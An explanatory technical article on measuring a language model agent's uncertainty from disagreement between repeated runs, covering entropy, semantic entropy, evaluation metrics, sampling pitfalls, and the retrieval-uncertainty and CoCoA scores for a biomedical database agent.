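# Estimating a language model agent's uncertainty from disagreement between repeated runs

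## Agents, repeated runs and entropy

A language model agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, calling a tool such as a search engine or a database, reading the result, and using it to choose the next step. Language models usually generate text by drawing each token (a word or a piece of one) at random from a probability distribution, so two attempts at the same task can diverge early and end with different answers. In one branch of uncertainty quantification, the study of when to trust a model's output, researchers run the agent several times on the same task, measure how much the runs disagree, and treat strong disagreement as a warning that the result may be wrong. They usually measure disagreement by entropy, which they have applied to final answers and, in a score called retrieval uncertainty, to the documents an agent chose to read.

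### The agent loop

Many agents follow a pattern from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the resulting observation, and repeats the cycle. A thought only adds to the text that the model reads at later steps and changes nothing in the outside world. For question answering, the ReAct agent had three actions on Wikipedia. *Search* returned the first five sentences of a named page, or suggested similar titles if the page didn't exist. *Lookup* returned the next sentence containing a given string on the page, and *finish* submitted an answer.

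Suppose someone asks such an agent in what year the ferry at Harwick, an invented port, stopped running, and runs it three times.

- In run 1 the agent searches for "Harwick ferry", reads on that page that the service ended in 1974, and answers 1974.
- In run 2 it reasons that a bridge probably replaced the ferry, and searches for "Harwick Bridge". It reads that the ferry closed in the week the bridge opened, in 1974, and answers 1974.
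- In run 3 it searches for "Harwick", lands on the page about the town, and looks up "ferry" there. The first matching sentence concerns an older steam ferry that closed in 1931, and the agent answers 1931.

A trajectory, or run, is the full record of one attempt, with its actions, tool results and final answer. A source is a unit of evidence that the agent can choose. The sources here are three Wikipedia pages, but they may also be tables, documents or whole databases in other settings.

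### Shannon entropy

Two of the three runs gave the same year, so answer agreement, the share of runs that give the most common answer, is two thirds. Entropy takes in the whole spread of answers, where agreement looks only at the winner. Claude Shannon's formula is

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of runs that produced a given outcome and the sum runs over all the outcomes. Five runs that all give one answer have a single outcome with p = 1, and since log 1 = 0, the entropy is zero. If three runs give one answer and two give another, the entropy is −(0.6 × log 0.6 + 0.4 × log 0.4) = 0.306 + 0.367 = 0.673, using natural logarithms. Five different answers give log 5, the highest value that five runs can reach.

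| Split of five answers | Answer agreement | Entropy (natural log) | Entropy (base 2, "bits") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 3–2 | 60% | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | 20% | 1.61 | 2.32 |

A 3–1–1 split has the same agreement as a 3–2 split, 60%, but a higher entropy (0.95), because the minority runs also disagree with each other. The base of the logarithm changes only the unit, so entropies from two papers are directly comparable only if both used the same base.

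### Two ancestors: self-consistency and semantic entropy

The agent methods are based on two earlier methods for single answers, neither of which involved tools. The models those methods used are now outdated, but later work kept the same logic.

In 2022 the usual way to solve maths problems with a language model was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled forty chains instead of one and took a majority vote over the final answers. They hypothesised that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer even when they differ, while mistaken ones lead to many different answers. In one of their examples, a cyclist makes two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The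 model's most likely chain put 40 miles between the stops, but sampled chains reached the correct answer of 25 miles in two different ways. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

Wang and colleagues sampled repeatedly mainly to improve accuracy, but they also noticed that the share of samples that agreed with the most common answer correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K. They suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence. Yao and colleagues soon used this idea to decide when a question needed tools. They sampled 21 chains of thought without tools, and if the most common answer got fewer than half of the votes, they sent the question to the ReAct agent, which could look things up. On Fever, a benchmark of claims to check against Wikipedia, the combination scored 64.6%, against 60.4% for voting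 alone and 60.9% for the agent alone.

Voting requires answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers or options from a list. Free text breaks this, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as two answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, dealt with the problem by computing entropy over meanings. Semantic entropy takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
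2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question; a second, smaller language model makes that judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and take the entropy over the groups.

In their worked example, a model gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94. Grouping the first two, which mean the same thing, gives a combined probability of 0.9 and lowers the entropy to 0.33. The grouping depends on the accuracy of the judge, which in their tests agreed with hand labels on 92.7% of answers from one dataset and 95.5% from another.

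Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version that needs no access to the model's probabilities, in which p is the fraction of sampled answers in each group. The calculation is the same as in the table above, but with groups of answers in place of identical ones, and it performed about as well as the original. The score is meant to detect "confabulations", answers that are wrong and arbitrary, so that a new random seed may change them. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might name the right variant of a protein on one attempt and a wrong variant on the next. The method is not meant to detect mistakes that a model repeats every time.

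Measuring semantic entropy requires repeated runs. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, put the computation at five to ten times that of a single answer. They trained a simple classifier to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal activations during one answer, which took much less computation than sampling but was less accurate.

### Why one number may not be enough for an agent

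Either method would work on the three Harwick answers and would give a 2–1 split. But a score computed only from final answers doesn't show that runs 1 and 2, which agree on 1974, relied on different pages, and so corroborate each other in a way that two readings of the same page would not. It also doesn't show where run 3 went wrong. The error occurred at its first search, and the agent's later steps were sensible given the page it had.

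Real trajectories have both features. Yao and colleagues randomly drew 50 correct and 50 incorrect ReAct trajectories from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, and sorted them by hand. They found that 6% of the correct answers relied on invented facts or reasoning, and 23% of the failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model struggled to recover. The samples are small and the model is old, so these percentages may not apply to current agents.

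*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this point by treating a trajectory as a chain of actions, observations and environment states. Measured by entropy, the uncertainty of the whole chain is the uncertainty of the initial request plus, for every turn, the uncertainty of the action and of the observation that follows it. Most work on single answers keeps just one of these terms, the uncertainty of the answer given the question. An agent's uncertainty can also fall during a run, since it can query a database or ask the user what they meant. An agent that is unsure at its first turn and checks may be justifiably confident by its fifth, which is why Oh and colleagues object to methods that only pass uncertainty forward from step to step.

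### Lack of knowledge and real ambiguity

Disagreement between runs can have two causes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from something the model does not know but could in principle find out. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data, and more knowledge cannot remove it. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) illustrates the first with a well-defined question about a niche fact and the second with "Who won the championship in 2024?", which does not specify the championship. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives a subtler example of ambiguity from an existing dataset, a question that asks what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word. "Dyslexia" and "anagram" are both valid answers, so if five runs split 3–2 between them, the entropy is 0.67 even though no run is wrong.

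Ambiguity can also lower entropy. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models often pick one arbitrary reading of an unclear question and answer it confidently. As a result, uncertainty scores were lower on ambiguous questions than on questions the models got wrong. Since ambiguity can raise or lower entropy, the score alone can't establish that the model is ignorant or that the question was clear.

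The standard method for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty needs several models. The entropy of each model's own predictions, averaged across the models, counts as aleatoric, and the remaining disagreement between the models counts as epistemic. Repeated runs of one model give only the total, and Farquhar and colleagues state that they do not distinguish the two kinds. Even with several models, the separation is doubtful. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, meaning they measured nearly the same thing.

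Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the definitions themselves conflict. For example, a learner might have narrowed a yes-or-no question down to two hypotheses, "certainly yes" and "certainly no". Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but close to its minimum if the term means how many hypotheses remain. Agents also make it harder to separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty, because uncertainty from an unclear question becomes reducible once the agent can ask for clarification, and a gap in knowledge may prove irreducible if every search finds nothing. Oh and colleagues list another ambiguity, peculiar to agents, as an open problem. At many steps several actions are equally valid, as with the ferry page and the bridge page, so an agent's choices can vary in the same way whether it is picking among good options or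 guessing.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way split too crude for language models but useful as a conceptual foundation, which seems about right. Anyone reading a disagreement score should consider which of the two kinds of uncertainty produced it, but shouldn't expect to learn this from the score alone.

### How to grade an uncertainty score

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, gets six right and four wrong, and each result is given a confidence score. Entropy works equally well as the score if low entropy is read as high confidence.

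| Task | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Result | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. The success ranks higher in 20 of them. In the other four, failure D outranks successes E, F and H, and failure G outranks success H. The AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

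Selective prediction means answering only when the confidence passes a threshold and abstaining otherwise. Coverage is the share of tasks that the agent answers. With a threshold of 0.80, the agent answers tasks A to E, so coverage drops to 50% and accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The one remaining error is task D. Excluding it requires a threshold above 0.92, which leaves three tasks, all answered correctly.

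The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) summarizes all the possible thresholds in one number. It is calculated from the accuracy on the most confident task, then on the two most confident, and so on up to all ten. These accuracies average 0.811. A perfect ranking of the same ten results would average 0.887, and a random one 0.600. The PRR is the score's gain over random divided by the largest possible gain, which is 0.211 / 0.287, or 0.74. A PRR of 0 means the score is no better than random rejection, and 1 means it ranks the results perfectly.

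Calibration measures whether the stated confidence matches how often the agent is right. Tasks A to E have an average confidence of 0.94 and an accuracy of 0.80, while tasks F to J have an average confidence of 0.50 and an accuracy of 0.40, so the score is overconfident in both halves. Halving every confidence would change the calibration but not the AUROC or PRR, which depend only on how the confidences are ordered. Calibration can't be assessed for a raw entropy, such as 0.67, until someone fits a conversion from entropy to probability.

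The scores do reasonably well on single answers. Across 30 combinations of datasets and models, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, against 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. The first figures for agents are weaker. Oh and colleagues tested three scores that need little computation on τ²-bench, where an agent talks to a simulated customer and calls tools on the customer's behalf. Two scores used token probabilities, and the third was the model's own stated confidence. The AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69 across two models and two domains, retail and telecom. Some of these values rest on little evidence because one model succeeded on 96.5% of its telecom tasks, leaving few failures to rank. Oh and colleagues did not test disagreement between repeated runs, which they consider too computationally demanding for long tasks.

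## How repeated runs are sampled

A disagreement score depends on how someone produced the runs as well as on the agent. The usual procedure is:

1. Fix the wording of the task, the model, its instructions and its tools.
2. Set the sampling temperature above zero, so that the model does not always pick its most likely next token.
3. Run the agent from a fresh state, with nothing left over from an earlier run.
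4. Log every action with its arguments, every source the agent opened, every tool result and the final answer.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are K runs.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions at a temperature of 0.7, for 8,000 runs in total. For each question, the agent could search ten paragraphs by title, retrieve the text of any of them, and submit an answer. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting. It used a temperature of 1.0, the default at most providers, to measure agents as people deploy them.

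Some researchers compare the other runs with a single reference run. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, recorded one run at temperature 0 and three more at 0.7, then measured how closely the three matched the first. Their scores estimate whether the reference run succeeded, whereas Mehta's estimate whether the most common answer is right. The two designs can give very different results for the same four runs. If the reference run answers 1931 and the other three answer 1974, answer agreement is 75%, but none of the three matches the reference.

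### Temperature

At temperature T, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1, they have 0.88 and 0.12 at T = 0.7, and 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the runs more alike without changing the model's underlying probabilities.

Mehta tested the effect of temperature on 20 questions, with five runs per setting. Llama 3.1 70B produced an average of 2.3 different action sequences at temperature 0 and 3.3 at 0.7, and its accuracy was 82% at both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 1.0 to 1.7 sequences, and its accuracy stayed at 85%. So a disagreement threshold tuned at one temperature won't carry over to another.

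Temperature can also change how well an agent performs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports results from 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks from GitHub. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at 0. Another, built on Devstral-2, did equally well at 0.2 and 0. Runs sampled at a different temperature from the one an agent normally uses may therefore not represent its normal behavior.

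The temperature setting may also have no effect. When Mehta first ran Gemini 3 Pro at a temperature of 0.7, more than 99% of the runs had identical action sequences. The service did not fully apply the temperature until Mehta also set top_p, which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a given total. With top_p at 0.95, the average rose to 3.2 different sequences per ten runs. This is surprising because lowering top_p normally reduces variety. If Mehta had not noticed the problem, Gemini would have looked extremely confident on nearly every question. Identical runs do not strictly violate the assumption of independence, but ten identical runs provide no more information than one. It seems sensible to repeat a few open-ended tasks first and check that the runs differ.

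Runs can differ even at temperature 0. Rounding errors and the way a server groups requests can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 that matched for 93 tokens, after which one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched only a guessed file and put its fix in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task. For DeepSWE-preview, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 moved the median first difference from token 5 to token 56. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents on personal computers, notes that providers of hosted models hide parts of their decoding, and that runs may vary even when users fix every visible setting.

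### Independent draws from one distribution

The statistics of repeated runs assume that the runs are independent draws from one distribution. In the formal model of Oh and colleagues, the state of the environment consists of the interaction log and the contents of any database behind the tools, so starting a run from a fresh state means resetting both.

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independent sampling from one distribution. It requires only that reordering the runs leaves their joint probability unchanged, so exchangeable runs can still depend on each other. Suppose ten runs all use the same saved copy of the web, and that copy lacks the page on the Harwick ferry. The order of the runs makes no difference, but the missing page affects all of them. Their agreement is evidence of how the agent behaves with that copy, but may be weak evidence of how it would behave with another.

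Mehta's main example of a violation is a database that earlier runs modify. If the agent books the last seat on a flight in run 1, it finds the flight full in run 2 and books another. The runs disagree even though the agent may have followed the same policy in both. Shared memory tends to cause the opposite error. If an agent mistakenly saves "the Harwick ferry closed in 1931" to its notes, it may read the note in nine later runs and repeat the mistake, so that those runs appear to confirm it. Oh and colleagues restrict their model to a single episode, and list agents whose memory, tools or parameters change between episodes as an open problem.

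Live search is harder to control. A search engine may reorder its results between runs, so the agent may open a different page. *HippoCamp* lists search ordering among the causes of variation between runs. Researchers can avoid this variation by using a fixed collection of documents, as Mehta did, or simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, as Yagubyan did. Differences between runs then come from the model. But as Yagubyan acknowledges, agents may look more consistent in such a setting than they would with real tools.

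The same person might also have phrased the task differently, and ten runs on one phrasing cannot show whether that would have changed the agent's answer.

### How many runs are enough

With independent runs, it is possible to calculate how far the observed agreement may be from the agent's true tendency. Take one particular answer, such as 1974, and count 1 for each run that gives it and 0 for each run that doesn't. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of such counts can stray from the underlying probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is no larger than

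ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2k)

where k is the number of runs. Mehta applies this to the agreement score. At δ = 0.05, which corresponds to 95% confidence, ε is 0.78 for three runs, 0.43 for ten and 0.30 for twenty. Three unanimous runs therefore guarantee only that the answer's true probability is at least 0.22. Mehta calls the bound vacuous at k = 3 and informative from about k = 20. The inequality is cautious, since it has to hold for any distribution between 0 and 1. For ten unanimous runs it gives a lower limit of 0.57, while an exact binomial calculation gives 0.69.

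However, the argument has a gap, because Mehta's proof uses an answer fixed before the runs, the one the agent is most likely to give, while the agreement score uses whichever answer is most common in the runs. Choosing the answer afterwards biases the score upwards. For example, if an agent is equally likely to answer 1974 or 1931, its true agreement is 0.50. Three runs can only split 3–0 or 2–1, so the observed agreement is always at least two thirds, and it averages 0.75.

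| Runs | ε at δ = 0.05 | Lower limit if all runs agree, for an answer fixed in advance | Average observed agreement when the true value is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 185 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

Entropy estimated from a few runs tends to be too low, which also makes the agent look more certain than it is. In this example the true entropy is 0.69 (natural logarithm), but the average estimate from three runs is 0.48. One way to repair the bound is to choose the answer from one batch of runs and measure its share in a second batch. Because the answer is fixed before the second batch begins, the inequality applies to that batch without correction.

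Even a very precise estimate of agreement does not measure correctness. If the search tool always lists the page about the town first, 185 runs might all answer 1931, even though the ferry closed in 1974. The true probability that a run answers 1931 would then almost certainly be above 0.90.

In practice, researchers use far fewer runs than the bound calls for. This can be reasonable because the bound concerns the estimate for a single task, whereas AUROC measures how well a score ranks many tasks, and a noisy score can still rank them better than chance. Bouchard and Chauhan varied the sample size for a score that uses a second model to judge whether two runs reached the same outcome. Across 15 combinations of models and customer-service domains, the average AUROC rose from 0.63 with one extra run to 0.68 with three, and for several scores it was still rising. Yagubyan split each set of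 ten runs into halves and computed the similarity of the tool sequences within each half. The two results had a moderate correlation of 0.66, and Yagubyan recommends at least 30 runs for future work.

### Simulated users

Bouchard and Chauhan ran part of their study on τ²-bench, where a second language model plays the customer. They set that model's temperature to 0 to limit its variation, but its replies still depend on what the agent writes. If the agent opens one run by asking for a booking number and another by asking what went wrong, the customer will reveal different facts first, and the rest of the two conversations may differ as well. Disagreement between runs therefore reflects variation in both the agent and the customer. The simulated customer can also make mistakes that cause a failure the agent could not have prevented.

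The customer's share is difficult to subtract. Oh and colleagues had the agent's model estimate how probable each of the customer's messages was, but its estimates differed markedly from those of the model that played the customer. With real users the problem is more basic, because the same customer can't make the same request ten times with no memory of the earlier conversations.

### Resampling only the next action

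Bouchard and Chauhan also tried a method that leaves the customer out. They took 50 recorded runs on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. At each of the 647 points where the agent had to choose an action, they kept the transcript fixed and sampled the next action five times at temperature 0.7, without executing any of the samples. They then measured how often the samples matched the recorded action.

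The resulting scores were little better than guessing at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones. The best score, average agreement on the action's name, had an AUROC of 0.588. Only 12 of the 50 runs succeeded, and Bouchard and Chauhan describe the test as underpowered. They suggest that re-running the whole task gives a stronger signal, but their data for this model and domain are not enough to confirm this. The best score from full runs had an AUROC of 0.647, with a 95% interval from 0.461 to 0.810, which includes both 0.588 and chance.

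Next-action sampling is still likely to miss how uncertainty at one step affects later steps. Once the agent has opened the page about the town of Harwick, looking up "ferry" there is the obvious next step, and all five samples may agree on it. The main uncertainty was in the first search, but the fixed transcript includes only one outcome of that search. In a full re-run, the agent could open the ferry page instead and end up with a different year. Next-action sampling also can't show whether the agent would have recovered from a bad choice, because it doesn't carry out the alternative actions.

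### Cost and side effects

K runs cost about K times as much as one. Mehta puts three runs at $0.03 to $0.15 per HotpotQA question, depending on the model, so twenty would cost $0.20 to $1.00. That is affordable for many uses, but those runs averaged only four or five steps. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens for 60,000 coding runs, or about 426,000 tokens per run. At that rate, ten runs on one coding task take about 4.3 million tokens, which would cost about $4.30 at an illustrative price of $1 per million. Running them in parallel saves time but not tokens. By comparison, asking the agent how confident it is takes one more call to the model.

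Someone who accepts an answer only when three runs agree can skip the third run whenever the first two differ. For long tasks, though, Oh and colleagues' objection that repeated sampling costs too much still applies, and *HippoCamp* allows single-run results where cost or platform limits rule out repetition.

Repeated runs can also do harm. In one of Yagubyan's tasks, the agent has to find Alice's address and email her that a meeting has moved to 3pm. Ten runs with a real mail account would send her ten emails. Yagubyan also mentions the risk of conflicting calendar events, and repeated bookings, payments or deletions could be much worse. The experiment avoided the problem by using simulated tools. Running a deployed agent repeatedly would require a disposable copy of every system it can change, and its operators usually can't copy an outside service such as an airline's booking system. Sampling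 the next action without executing it avoids these side effects, but the evidence for that method is weak so far.

Bouchard and Chauhan point out that they computed all their scores on completed runs, so if the reference run used real tools, the warning would arrive after the agent had acted.

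## Entropy over the sources an agent chooses

The first two Harwick runs gave the same year but relied on different pages, and a score computed only from their answers cannot reflect that difference. Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Agents That Know When They Don't Know*, built a score from such differences. Their agent summarizes biomedical databases that contain many tables. They run it five times on each task, note which tables each run queried, and compute an entropy for every table. The average of these entropies is retrieval uncertainty, or u_ret. The paper appeared at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop and its experiments are small, but it gives the fullest account of the method.

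### The agent and its tools

In one task, the agent has to identify biomarkers, here molecular features associated with survival in a given type of cancer. Gene activity may be in one table and survival times in another, so the agent must find the relevant tables, join them and describe the result. In other tasks, it has to report the median survival time or correlations between different kinds of molecular data.

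The agent can query a database in SQL, look up the column names and types of a table, run Python code on the results, or commit a summary, which ends the run. It may make up to six tool calls before committing. Stoisser and colleagues tried limits between four and ten and found only marginal improvement above six.

The environment is deterministic, so differences between runs come from the model rather than the tools, which makes u_ret easier to interpret. Lin, Lan and colleagues (*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, 2026) point out that noisy tools and changing environments add uncertainty that a model cannot estimate by examining itself.

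### Computing u_ret

The calculation has six steps:

1. Run the agent K times on the same task.
2. For each run, list the set of tables it touched. Stoisser and colleagues take these from the SQL queries, so a table whose columns the agent merely looked up apparently doesn't count.
3. Combine the K sets into one candidate set, C, which contains every table that at least one run touched.
4. For each table t in C, calculate p̂, the share of runs that touched it.
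5. Calculate the entropy of the yes-or-no outcome "this run touched table t":

 H(t) = −[p̂ log p̂ + (1 − p̂) log(1 − p̂)] / log 2

6. Average H(t) over all the tables in C. The result is u_ret.

Dividing by log 2 converts the entropy to bits, so H(t) ranges from 0, when every run touched the table, to 1, when exactly half did.

Suppose the agent looks for biomarkers of survival in lung cancer, and K = 5. The five runs touch four tables between them:

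| Table | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | p̂ | H(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival times | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1.0 | 0 |
| Gene activity | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| MicroRNA | yes | no | yes | no | no | 0.4 | 0.97 |
| DNA methylation | no | no | no | no | yes | 0.2 | 0.72 |

The four entropies add up to 2.41, so u_ret is 2.41 / 4, or 0.60. The database may have dozens of other tables, but the calculation excludes them because no run accessed them.

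Each table needs its own entropy because a run can use several tables. In this example, the shares of runs that use each table add up to 2.4, so they don't form a single distribution. The shares of runs that give each final answer do form one, since they add up to 1 when every run gives only one answer.

With five runs, H(t) can only be 0, 0.72 or 0.97, so u_ret can't exceed 0.97. Stoisser and colleagues measured an average of 0.84 before they trained the agent, which is close to that maximum. All five runs must have agreed on at most about 13% of the candidate tables in an average task.

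### CoCoA, the score for the summary

Two runs can query the same tables and still draw opposite conclusions. Stoisser and colleagues therefore also score the text of the summaries with *CoCoA* ("Confidence and Consistency-based Approaches"), a method from Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025). It multiplies a confidence term by a consistency term.

The confidence term is perplexity, which measures how improbable the model found its own text:

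u_Perp = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token))

where T is the number of tokens in the summary and the sum runs over all of them. If the model gave every token a probability of 1, the perplexity is 1. If it gave every token a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1/0.8, or 1.25. Lower values mean higher confidence.

The consistency term compares one summary with the K − 1 others. A smaller language model, trained to judge how similar two texts are in meaning, rates each pair from 0 to 1. The inconsistency is 1 minus the average rating, and

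u_CoCoA = inconsistency × perplexity

If a summary has similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 with the other four, its inconsistency is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If its perplexity is 1.25, its CoCoA score is 1.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.31.

Stoisser and colleagues want to catch conflicts between runs. In their example, one run reports that high activity of genes X, Y and Z goes with shorter survival in aggressive cancers, and another reports no correlation between those genes and survival. Each summary is plausible by itself, so a reader would notice the problem only by comparing them.

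Vashurin and colleagues admit that multiplying the two terms is a heuristic, but in their tests on question answering, translation and summarization it worked better than adding them. Comparing the delivered text with the other samples also worked better than averaging the similarity of all pairs, which is less specific to the text the user will see. The benefit over perplexity alone varied by task. In one setup, close to that of Stoisser and colleagues, the system delivered its most probable sample. For translation in this setup, CoCoA raised the PRR (the share of the ideal gain from rejecting bad outputs) from 0.56 to 0.62 with Llama 3.1 8B. For summaries, the PRR fell from 0.46 to 0.45 with Llama, stayed at 0.37 with Mistral 7B and rose from 0.28 to 0.31 with Falcon 3 7B. Most of the signal on summaries thus seems to come from perplexity, which needs only one run.

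A general similarity model may also fail to detect small but important differences, as Vashurin and colleagues warn in the case of maths problems. For example, it might rate two summaries as very similar if one gives a median survival of 14 months and the other 41 months, but they are otherwise nearly identical.

In the version that Stoisser and colleagues use, inconsistency can bring the score to zero, but perplexity can't. If all five summaries match, the inconsistency is 0, and so is the product, however high the perplexity. But perplexity is never below 1, so the product is never lower than the inconsistency, and an agent that confidently contradicts itself still gets a high score. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) describes CoCoA as giving high uncertainty only when a model is both unsure and inconsistent. That description fits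 a version whose confidence term can fall to zero, such as the negative log probability in the original work, but not this one.

### When the agent abstains

The agent declines to answer if

u_ret + u_CoCoA > 2κ

where κ (kappa) is a threshold that the user sets. Otherwise it delivers the summary with the lowest perplexity of the five, with both scores attached as a guide to its reliability. In the lung cancer example, the sum is 0.60 + 0.31 = 0.91. At κ = 0.5 the limit is 1, so the agent would answer.

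Because the rule adds the scores, consistent summaries can make up for an unstable choice of tables. Stoisser and colleagues say that a high u_ret makes the agent abstain. With five runs and κ = 0.5, however, u_ret can't do this alone, because its maximum of 0.97 is below the limit. If the runs had accessed completely different tables (u_ret = 0.72), the agent would still answer as long as the CoCoA score was no higher than 0.28.

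They chose the thresholds by having people inspect results on a validation set. They do not give its size, and they mention only a training set and an evaluation set when describing the tasks.

### Training and test design

The agent is based on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model that is small by current standards. Stoisser and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which runs the agent several times on a task and shifts the model towards the runs that earned more than the group's average. Their groups had four runs. Each run's reward had up to three parts:

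- The code reward depended on how many SQL queries or Python programs ran correctly. The first success earned 0.70 and the third brought the total to the maximum of 1.
- For the judge reward, OpenAI's o4-mini counted the distinct, relevant facts in the trajectory that had support in the data. Twenty facts earned the maximum of 1, and this reward had a weight of 4.
- The confidence reward was 1 divided by the perplexity of the summary. Its weight varied between experiments.

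u_ret was not part of the main training reward, because Stoisser and colleagues considered the extra sampling too expensive. They used it only afterwards, when the trained agent worked on new tasks.

The researchers tested the agent on two databases. The public one, MLOmics, has 45 tables of mostly raw measurements from 8,314 patient samples across 32 types of cancer. The other, internal to their organization, has over 2,000 tables, many of them linked in a tree-like structure, with summary statistics already calculated. Each database had 100 tasks, 80 for training and 20 for evaluation. The agent attempted each evaluation task five times.

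To grade a summary, o4-mini split it into claims, checked them against the database using procedures designed with domain experts, and labelled each one as correct or incorrect and as useful or not. The same model had supplied the judge reward, so the agent may have learned to write summaries that o4-mini in particular scores highly. Stoisser and colleagues compared the judge's scores with human scores on 40 queries and found a correlation of 0.64. The human scores also ranked the versions of the agent in the same order. This supports the comparisons between versions more than the exact percentages of correct claims.

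### Source disagreement was the weaker signal

| Database and version of the agent | Correct claims per summary | Share of claims correct | Average u_ret | PRR of u_ret | PRR of CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, before training | 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Public, trained | 8.4 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Public, trained and filtered | 9.9 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Internal, before training | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
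| Internal, trained | 7.2 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Internal, trained and filtered | 8.4 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

Both scores did better than random rejection, but u_ret's PRR was 0.09 to 0.17 lower than CoCoA's in every row. No single row is conclusive, because the reported spreads are 0.06 to 0.09 for each value and there were only 20 tasks per database. But the direction is fairly consistent. Stoisser and colleagues trained the agent under five reward schedules in all, and across both databases CoCoA had the higher PRR in nine of the ten comparisons and tied in the other. These comparisons are not independent, because they share the same tasks.

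CoCoA's better result is unsurprising, because the PRR here measures how well a score predicts the share of correct claims in a summary, and CoCoA is calculated from the summaries. u_ret covers an earlier stage, so it can't detect errors the agent makes after finding the right tables, such as joining them on the wrong column.

Despite its low PRR, u_ret could still be useful alongside CoCoA if it is high on tasks where the summaries agree but are wrong, rather than mainly on tasks CoCoA already flags. Stoisser and colleagues report neither the correlation between the two scores nor the PRR of their sum, so their results don't show whether adding u_ret would help.

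### The gain from filtering

Filtering raised the share of correct claims from 0.82 to 0.94 on the public database and from 0.84 to 0.90 on the internal one. The share of useful claims also rose, from 0.39 to 0.43 and from 0.71 to 0.78. The accuracy gains are sizeable, but it is not possible to tell how much of them came from u_ret.

The filter uses the sum of both scores, and Stoisser and colleagues did not test it with either score removed. The filtering step also selects the summary with the lowest perplexity from each set of five, which may improve accuracy even if the agent never abstains. So the gain could come from u_ret, CoCoA, choosing the most confident summary, or some combination. A fair test would apply each part separately to the same recorded runs and make every version answer the same number of tasks.

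The figures for the filtered agent also leave out the tasks it declined. On the internal database, its results match those for κ = 0.5, which have a coverage of 70% (14 of the 20 tasks), leaving six tasks without a summary.

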